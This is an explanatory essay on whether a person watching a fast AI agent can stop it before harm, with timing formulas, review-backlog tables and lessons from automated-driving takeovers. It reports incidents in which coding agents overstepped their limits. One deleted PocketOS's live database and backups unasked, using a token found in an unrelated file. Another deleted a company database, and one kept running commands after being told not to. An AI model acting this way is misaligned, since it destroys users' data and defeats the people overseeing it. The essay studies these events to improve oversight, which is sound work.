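# Whether a Person Watching a Fast AI Agent Can Stop It in Time

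## How agents act and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through software and reading the result. People use agents to write and run code, sort email, answer customers, update records and trade. An agent with the right permissions can delete a folder, send a message or move money within seconds. A common safeguard is live intervention, in which a person watches the agent as it runs and stops or redirects it before it does harm. That person has to notice a problem, work out what it is and give the command, usually while the agent keeps working.

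### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs surrounding software, called the harness, to act. The harness gives the model a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects and returns the result. Each action outside the model's text, such as a command, a database request or a sent message, is a tool call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model infers a next step, invokes a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished, the harness reaches a limit or a person stops it.

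Suppose a small online shop has charged some customers twice, and the owner tells an agent to refund them and let them know.

1. The agent asks the payments database for every customer with two identical charges on the same day. The database returns 14 names.
2. It opens the first customer's order to check that the second charge really was a mistake.
3. It sends the payment company a refund request and gets back a confirmation.
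4. It writes a note in the order record that the money has gone out.
5. It emails the customer.

Then it repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other 13 customers, which makes 57 tool calls in all. No step needs the owner. Suppose some of the 14 customers bought the same thing twice on purpose, and the check in step 2 is too shallow to catch this. The mistake is then present from the first call, and the first wrong refund could go out on the third call.

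Zhu and Cai argue that an assessment should cover the model, harness, environment and whoever delegated the task together, because a weak model can have broad credentials while a strong one has none. The same applies to assessing a stop button, because how much damage a call can do, and how soon, depends at least as much on the payment company and the mail server as on the model.

### Commits, safe states and control on paper

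An action commits when it becomes lasting or visible to others. An email, for example, commits when the mail server sends it, not while it is still a draft. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect after that moment without too much expense or harm. The sent email is a clear example. The refund is less clear because the shop could charge the customer again, and whether that is acceptable is a judgment about customers rather than software.

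An agent's work can still cause harm after the agent is stopped. A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. The refund agent is in a safe state when it has finished with one customer and not yet started on the next. If it stops between steps 3 and 4, it has sent the money but not recorded the payment, so whoever restarts the job may pay the same customer twice.

Nominal control is control that a person formally has but cannot use in time to change the outcome. A stop button beside a list of refunds gives only nominal control over any refund that appears on the list after the payment company has paid it. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

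Irreversible actions seem to be rare on average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify about a million tool calls from its customers' systems, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Claude classified each call in isolation, and a sample of calls gives more weight to long programming jobs, with their many file edits. An average across all agents is also not much help in judging a particular one. In the refund job, 14 of the 57 calls, about a quarter, are emails to customers.

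### Four moments for a person to act

A person writes the instructions and sets the permissions before the run. The shop owner could cap each refund at $100, or give the agent no email tool. A person can also approve or refuse individual actions before the agent takes them, and can intervene during the run. Afterwards, someone can audit what happened and repair what can still be repaired.

Some people already leave out the middle two. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that wakes five times a day and starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on eight of the developer's software projects. Holloran files the work the night before, and the agent delivers its changes as proposals for Holloran to review and merge later. Nobody needs to watch, because no change to the code takes effect until a person approves it. This works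 well for code because changes are easy to hold back and compare with the old version. It would work much less well for the refund job unless the payment company offered something similar.

Many users begin by approving an agent's actions before it takes them. Claude Code asks for consent to each action by default. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

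With practice, people shift from approving an agent's actions toward watching it work. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between two human inputs) among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring, which is fair, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Most of these interruptions look like steering, so they are weak evidence that the same people would catch a bad deletion before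 it happened.

The agent can also hand control back on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Such pauses help only when the model recognizes that it is unsure, and an agent that mistakes deliberate purchases for duplicates may not be unsure enough to ask.

### In the loop and on the loop

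*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output or making decisions. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which the agent cannot go ahead until a person consents. With a "human on the loop", the agent goes ahead unless the person stops it.

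The difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop shows when that person does nothing. If a shop owner who must confirm each of 14 refunds has gone to lunch, none go out. If the owner was only supposed to watch the refunds scroll past and stop any bad ones, all 14 go out. A slow person in the loop delays the shop's work, but a slow person on the loop leaves the shop unprotected, because the stop has to take effect before the damage is done.

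A person in the loop may stop paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They also argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than an overseer can meaningfully review them. This problem is worst for a person who is only watching.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a looser arrangement, "management by exception", in which a coordinating agent turns a backlog into continuous work and the person steps in only when things fail. The person isn't really watching here either. Whether this protects anyone depends on how the person learns of a failure and which actions the agents have already committed by then.

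### How fast, how long and how many in late 2026

Models produce text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of measurements from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists Anthropic's September 2026 model at 62 tokens a second. The firm put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 54. Lighter models can be much faster. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 204, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. At 62 tokens a second, Anthropic's model writes about 2,800 words a minute. An adult reads perhaps 240, so the model writes about twelve times faster than a person watching it can read, and Gemini 3.5 Flash writes nearly forty times faster.

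Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100, and about 2,400 words of output. A person needs about ten minutes to read that many words, while a model running at 62 tokens a second writes them in less than one. Users who knew the subject well might have made the best overseers, but they had more to follow. An instruction set off 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words in novice sessions.

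Figures for tool calls per minute are harder to find. The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's February data, and ten actions in that time would be one every four or five seconds. This is a rough estimate because it divides a median duration by an average number of actions from a somewhat different period. The typical gap is probably longer, since a few very long turns pull the average up.

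Time per task varies widely with the model and with how much reasoning the user pays for. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and, for GPT-6 Astra, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The tasks come from the firm's benchmark index, and the times, in minutes, include only the model's computing.

| Model and setting | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins |
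|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 41.5 | 198 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37.0 | 145 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 19.2 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 3.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.6 | 5 |

The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, needed 0.6 minutes per task.

The right-hand column shows that a slow agent does not necessarily give its watcher more time. Pauses between tool calls may well be shorter than the times in that column, but the watcher can use only the interval between the first visible sign of trouble and the commit. A model may reason for three minutes and then issue a complete command that the harness runs at once, and the long silence beforehand does not lengthen that interval.

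Most agent turns are short when a user is present. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Those figures predate the current models and exclude sessions like Holloran's, which start without a user and which Anthropic later described as a substantial share of activity. Anthropic also noted in February that systems of several agents were already operating for hours on their own. For computer use, where the agent works through the screen as a person would, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

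According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a research organization that measures how long a task a model can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. This much-quoted number is the time a skilled human would need for the task, not the agent's running time, so it does not belong in this list. Zhu and Cai add that it is also not how long anyone can safely leave the agent alone.

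One person may watch several agents at once. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 69% of respondents used a single agent, but using several may be more common now. Groth (2026) explains in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* that over the summer OpenAI's Codex app began letting one agent thread start and message others. He quotes a user who has up to ten agents running on most days and jumps between them until "my brain is fried". Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today*, a software vendor's survey, gives a median of 5 agents and a mean of 10.7, though the question asked about the respondent's team. At the high end, *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. If ten agents each made a call every five seconds, one person would have to watch two calls a second.

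### The question

A person watching a fast agent can stop some harms in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent lost money, partly by repeatedly selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Anyone who checked the accounts once a day could have stopped those sales. An email to the wrong customer, however, becomes impossible to recall almost as soon as anyone can see it. Whether a watching person can change the outcome therefore depends on the harm, the speed and the safeguards, so it is not enough to ask whether a human is overseeing the agent.

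At one call every four or five seconds, the agent's 57 calls take about four minutes. If the shop owner needs one minute to spot the mistake and halt the agent, that is too late for the first three customers but in time for the other eleven. If the payment company held every refund for an hour before paying it, the same one-minute response could save all the money, but the first three emails would still have gone out.

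## Calculating whether a person can act in time

Live intervention prevents a harm only if the person and the stop mechanism together are faster than the harm. Human response time runs from the first visible sign of trouble until the person gives the stop command. Halt time runs from that command until the agent's effects on the world cease. Time to harm starts at the same first sign and ends when nobody can prevent the damage any longer. The test is then:

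human response time + halt time < time to harm

Suppose a photographer has an agent move an archive to a new disk by copying the folders and then deleting the originals. Some copies fail and an error message appears, 40 seconds before the agent is due to start deleting. The photographer needs 25 seconds to notice and read the message, realize that the originals must stay, and press stop. If the software then takes 5 seconds to abort, the agent stops after 30 seconds, 10 seconds before the deletion would start. If the software instead takes 20 seconds because it finishes its current command first, the total is 45 seconds and the deletion has already begun.

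Timing starts when the sign appears on a screen the person could be looking at, which may be well before the person notices it. A slow display also leaves less time to act. If the log refreshes only every ten seconds, the error may appear ten seconds late, which would use up the photographer's whole margin.

### How long each part takes

Human response time includes noticing, reading, understanding, deciding and giving the command. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) defines simple reaction time as the minimal time needed to respond to a stimulus. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, people pressed a key about 0.26 seconds after an arrow appeared on a screen. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* reports that published averages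 range from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The people tested knew what was coming and had nothing to work out, so someone watching an agent will need at least that long.

Reading takes much longer. Brysbaert's meta-analysis *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute.

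People looking for a mistake in difficult text may well read more slowly than that. Brysbaert describes several old reading tests in which students had to mark a word that did not fit in each paragraph. On a test with easy paragraphs, they read about 309 words a minute. On the Michigan test, which had college-level paragraphs, they read 212. On the similar Minnesota test, they read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. An agent's log is probably closer in difficulty to the Michigan and Minnesota tests. One researcher estimates that people can scan for a particular word faster, at perhaps 650 words a minute. A watcher could look for "delete" at that speed, but would still have to work out whether the deletion was a mistake.

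The time needed to understand code varies most of all. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) gave programmers 32 short pieces of code while recording their brain activity and eye movements. The simplest were a few lines long and could be understood within seconds. One hard piece took 83.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 53, and only 5 of 36 attempts at it were correct. *Comprehending Test Code* (Yu, 2019) found that, among 44 developers, those who already knew a project read its test code faster. Someone watching an agent write new code has less of that advantage because they haven't seen the code before.

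Two seconds is an optimistic guess for how long a person takes to decide and press a button within reach. Driving researchers have timed the whole response, from alert to action, in people taking over from automated cars. A watcher needs about 0.3 seconds to notice a familiar kind of command 20 words long, 5 to read it, perhaps 3 to understand it and 2 to act, or roughly ten seconds in total. With code as hard as the 83.5-second example, the total is nearly a minute and a half, and the watcher will probably have misunderstood the code.

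### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24.

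The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. To do this, it used an API token, a digital key that lets one program give orders to another, which it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, "volumeDelete", with the volume's ID. This erased the live database, which was on that volume, and the backups that Crane relied on.

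Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that Railway's system ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, because the token was valid. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick.

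The deletion became famous for taking nine seconds. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) applies this figure to the whole episode, "start to finish", but Crane wrote of "a 9-second API call", which covers only the request to Railway. The mismatch and the search for a token came earlier, and Crane did not say how long they took. He also did not explain how he measured the nine seconds, or when during them the data became unrecoverable by ordinary means.

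An average reader covers about 36 words in nine seconds, and most adults read between 26 and 45 words in that time. The command was shorter than that, so someone at the screen could have read it. They could not have told from the command which database was at risk, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. They would have had to look up that string elsewhere to connect it to the live system. They might still have objected, since nobody had requested any deletion.

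It would have been too late by then, because the action committed once Railway's server accepted the request, and a request normally takes a fraction of a second to arrive. If the command appears on the screen as the software sends it, time to harm is that fraction of a second, and even the 0.26-second keypress may not be fast enough. Pressing stop two or eight seconds later would have halted the agent but not Railway, which was already carrying out a valid request. A stop button on an agent can block the next call, but at PocketOS the first call did all the damage.

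A watcher could only have prevented the deletion by stopping the agent before it made the call. The first reason for suspicion came when the agent started looking for a token in files unrelated to its task. If it was making a call every four or five seconds, a typical rate for coding agents, and found the token three calls before the deletion, that left 12 to 15 seconds. A person who responded in ten seconds could just have stopped it, provided the stop worked almost at once. But agents often open unrelated files for good reasons, so only a very suspicious watcher would have responded that fast. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, written after Crane had gone through the session log with the company, concludes that the agent worked far faster than Crane could review. That fits the estimate, though ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and its article gives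 no timings.

Railway later recovered the data, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). In the meantime, Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that the full restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Some records of the incident don't reflect this, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which lists "significant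 data loss".

A careful user planning for such an event could not have counted on the recovery and would have had to treat the deletion as irreversible. After another Railway customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the call "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

Crane publicly contacted Railway within ten minutes, which was too late to stop a deletion that took effect immediately. Railway has since extended its 48-hour wait to deletions made through its API, so ten minutes would now be less than half a percent of the time available.

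### When actions come faster than anyone can review them

The timing inequality concerns one action that a person is already looking at. An agent that acts continuously also has to leave the person enough time to look at each action, which gives a volume condition:

actions per minute × seconds of review per action ≤ 60

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each. Each minute of the agent's activity then takes 300 seconds to review, so the reviewer can check only four of every 20 actions. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend no more than three seconds on each action, which is enough time to read 12 words. With two such agents, the limit is 1.5 seconds.

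A reviewer who takes the actions in order falls further behind the longer the agent runs.

| Minutes since the start | Actions taken | Actions reviewed | Age of the action under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 40 | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 120 | 24 minutes |

The age in the last column is part of human response time, because the sign of trouble was on the screen from the moment the agent acted. After five minutes, the next action the reviewer reads is already four minutes old, so the reviewer can no longer prevent any harm that becomes final sooner than that. In practice the reviewer is auditing past actions, though an organization chart would still describe the job as live oversight. If the agent stops after 100 actions, the reviewer finishes 20 minutes after it does.

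The reviewer could instead skip the backlog and always look at the newest action. That keeps the review current, but the reviewer misses four actions in five. Software that picks out the riskiest actions can improve on a random choice, though the reviewer then depends on the software to identify them.

A reviewer can fall behind even when the agent's average rate is manageable. An agent might average four actions a minute over an hour, which is as many as this reviewer can check, but take 20 of them in a single minute after a long pause. The reviewer needs five minutes to check those 20, so the last one waits about four minutes.

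Studies in which people label agents' mistakes show roughly how long a thorough review takes. Reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which looked for fabricated information in industrial workflows. For *Counsel* (2026), they needed about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and the paper calls reading them from end to end without guidance "prohibitively slow". Reading a run of that length would take almost three and a half hours at 238 words a minute, assuming three quarters of a word per token. In all three projects, an AI model had already marked likely errors. A watcher could work faster, because labeling data for research demands more care than spotting a dangerous command. But some current models finish a benchmark task in under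 a minute.

A person reading along would fall even further behind on a long programming run. According to *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced roughly 407,000 tokens, almost all of them code, while writing the core of an operating system in 38 minutes. At the same conversion rate, that output would take about 21 hours to read, though this estimate is rough because code does not divide neatly into words.

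### The chance of preventing a harm

Even when there is enough time, the person may be looking elsewhere or may not recognize the problem. The chance of prevention is a product:

chance that the person is looking × chance that they recognize the problem × chance that they are in time × chance that the stop works

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went well. The third is the share of those cases in which the timing inequality holds. It has to be a share because response times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 53 seconds for the hard piece of code. A person whose average response only just fits the time available will often be late.

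We can return to the photographer with invented but plausible numbers. The photographer is at the screen for 70% of the copying. The error is one line among hundreds, and someone at the screen would understand what it means for the originals 60% of the time. The 25-second response was fairly good, so we assume the photographer acts before the deletion in half of those cases. The stop works 95% of the time.

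0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20

The photographer prevents the loss about one time in five, although none of the four chances is very low. A perfect stop button would raise this only to 21%. If the agent waited long enough before deleting for the photographer to be in time in 90% of cases, the photographer would prevent the loss 36% of the time. If all four chances were 90%, that would rise to only 66%. To prevent nine losses in ten, four equal chances would each have to be above 97%.

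Recognition may be the easiest of the four to overestimate. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science examined agent runs that they knew had failed and looked, with no deadline, for the step that caused the failure. When two students labeled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two students who were both right would have chosen the same step, so both were right in at most 40.3% of pairs. If the students were equally accurate and worked independently, each was right at most about 63% of the time (the square root of 0.403).

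*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its three annotators had to give evidence for every step they marked as an error, and their agreement was 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A watcher's task is easier in one respect, because a watcher doesn't need to find the root cause of a failure to see that an agent should not be deleting a database. But the watcher has seconds instead of minutes, and has to notice the error among steps that are mostly fine.

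Crane recounts a December 2025 case that provides some direct evidence on the last factor too. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands.

The four chances also affect one another. A person who reads more carefully recognizes more problems but responds later, so raising the chance of recognition can lower the chance of responding in time. A recognition rate from a study where people had half an hour should not be multiplied by a chance of responding in time from a study where they pressed a key when they saw an arrow. Both need to be measured in people doing the actual job at the agent's actual speed.

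### Harm in one step and harm that builds up

The product suits harms that happen all at once, such as a deleted database, a sent email or a completed bank transfer. The person either prevents such a harm or doesn't. Other harms build up over minutes or hours, and there a late stop can still be worth a lot. If the damage accumulates at a steady pace, the share that a person saves is:

1 − (time from the first damage until the stop takes effect ÷ time the damage would have taken to finish)

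Suppose the photographer's agent deletes the originals folder by folder over ten minutes. A stop that takes effect one minute after the first deletion fails the timing inequality, but it saves 90% of the archive. If the agent deleted the whole archive with one command, the same stop would save nothing. The photographs are equally valuable in both cases, so an assessment has to consider how the agent carries out an action as well as what is at stake.

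Damage doesn't always accumulate steadily. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user data for two hours. Ending such an exposure after ten minutes would have cut its duration by 92%. That might have prevented all of the harm if nobody had found the data yet, but it would have prevented none if a thief had copied everything in the first minute.

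A slow mistake can also lead to a sudden one. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, lost a live database to Claude Code in March 2026. The agent had created duplicates by mistake and deleted the database while trying to clean them up. The deletion left no time to react, but the duplicates were a warning. The agent was also working through Terraform, a tool that can list its changes before making them. Grigorev later admitted that he had delegated both the planning and the execution to the agent, so nobody used that chance to check the changes first. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours.

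The deletion at PocketOS finished almost at once, but the outage did more damage with every hour it lasted. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Nobody could have stopped the deletion after the agent sent it on Friday afternoon, but a faster human response could have prevented much of the damage by restoring the bookings that evening, before the rental counters opened. Railway took 30 minutes to restore the data once its chief executive got involved. The company told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the request.

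## What automated driving shows about taking over at short notice

Researchers have timed thousands of drivers resuming control from automated cars, so there is far more evidence about this than about people stopping AI agents. An automated car may drive well for an hour and then reach roadworks it cannot handle. The car gives the driver a takeover request, a signal to resume control that is usually a sound, a dashboard message or a vibration.

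What the driver was doing before taking over depends on the level of automation, which the car industry rates on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must always watch the road and may have to step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. Someone watching an agent's log is much like a Level 2 driver, while someone who does other work until the agent asks a question is closer to a Level 3 driver.

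### How long drivers take

After a request to take over, the driver has to look up, take in the road and traffic, choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet back to the controls, and act. Researchers call this interval takeover time, which is the driving version of human response time. It starts at the request, or when the hazard appears if there is no request, and ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

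*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown.

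Drivers take over more slowly when the situation is less urgent. They averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. The 2.72-second figure therefore measures neither how fast people can take over nor how long they would take if they could choose.

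The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of each one.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
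| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a device has a large effect partly because drivers can take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to notice and understand the signal.

These averages are probably shorter than real drivers' response times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came after practice. A driver who has to take over once a year gets no such practice. The averages also exclude people who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may feel in less danger and so respond more slowly than they would on a road.

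An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest people are, and they are the most likely to crash. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting second task. When prompted to take over in non-dangerous conditions, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been doing the second task. The prompts came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest driver had good reason to expect one. At 70 mph, a car covers about 60 meters in 1.9 seconds and 800 meters in 25.7 seconds.

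Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of takeover times rather than the mean or median. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows the typical person is therefore likely to make the slowest people even slower.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

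Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, good or bad. Many studies count a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

In several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but dangerously, braking or steering hard. Eriksson warned that the lead time of around seven seconds used in some studies of emergencies could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly in ordinary handovers. A driver may have to do those things to avoid a crash, but on a quiet motorway they put other people at risk.

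Zhang and colleagues summarize two earlier reviews that tried to estimate how long a driver needs to take over well. One concluded that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and the other that ten seconds seems adequate. Both figures are well above the average of 2.72 seconds, which suggests that a distracted driver may need several more seconds to understand the road than to touch the controls. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their own data, because crashes come from extreme cases that averages do not describe.

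For someone supervising an agent, pressing stop is the equivalent of a driver's first touch of the controls. It can be a reasonable first response to anything puzzling if stopping is harmless. Deciding what to do next, such as approving the action or correcting the instructions, requires a fuller understanding of the situation, and takeover times are little help in estimating how long that takes.

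### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Uber instructed its safety drivers to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and intervene in emergencies.

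The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
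| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency, holds back braking, gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
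| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Two design decisions used up most of the time. Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber, worried about false alarms, had also programmed the system to do nothing for one second after detecting an emergency that called for very hard braking. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

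The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less time than a simple keypress usually takes. An alert one second earlier would have helped little, because drivers in urgent situations need 2.25 seconds on average. The system had been tracking something in the road for more than four seconds by then, but the operator could find out about it only by looking through the windshield.

The operator was not looking at the road ahead. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the phone. On an earlier pass of the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Judging by the takeover studies, two to four seconds is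 enough for many drivers but leaves little margin. Even a late response would have helped by slowing the car before it hit the woman.

The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. The report concludes that "humans are very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and that they become worse at it as the system improves.

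Uber had made the operator's task harder five months before the crash by removing the second operator from each car. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

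When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, allowed its own system to brake even when braking could only soften an impact, and gradually removed the one-second pause. The braking changes matter most for timing, because they protect a pedestrian even if both people in the car react too slowly.

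### What the rules require when nobody takes over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original rules took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

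The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and its duration the "transition phase". The car keeps driving during this phase, but when the request begins it must shut off any built-in screen the driver was using for something other than driving. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in its own lane or, if it can change lanes, in a safer place such as the hard shoulder. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

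Ten seconds matches the longer of the two estimates from the early reviews, and a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 meters in that time. It would not have been enough for the slowest driver in the Southampton experiment, who took 25.7 seconds. Under the regulation, however, the car stops if the driver responds too slowly. Stopping on a motorway is also dangerous, but less so than leaving the car with nobody controlling it, which is why the regulation uses the term "minimum risk".

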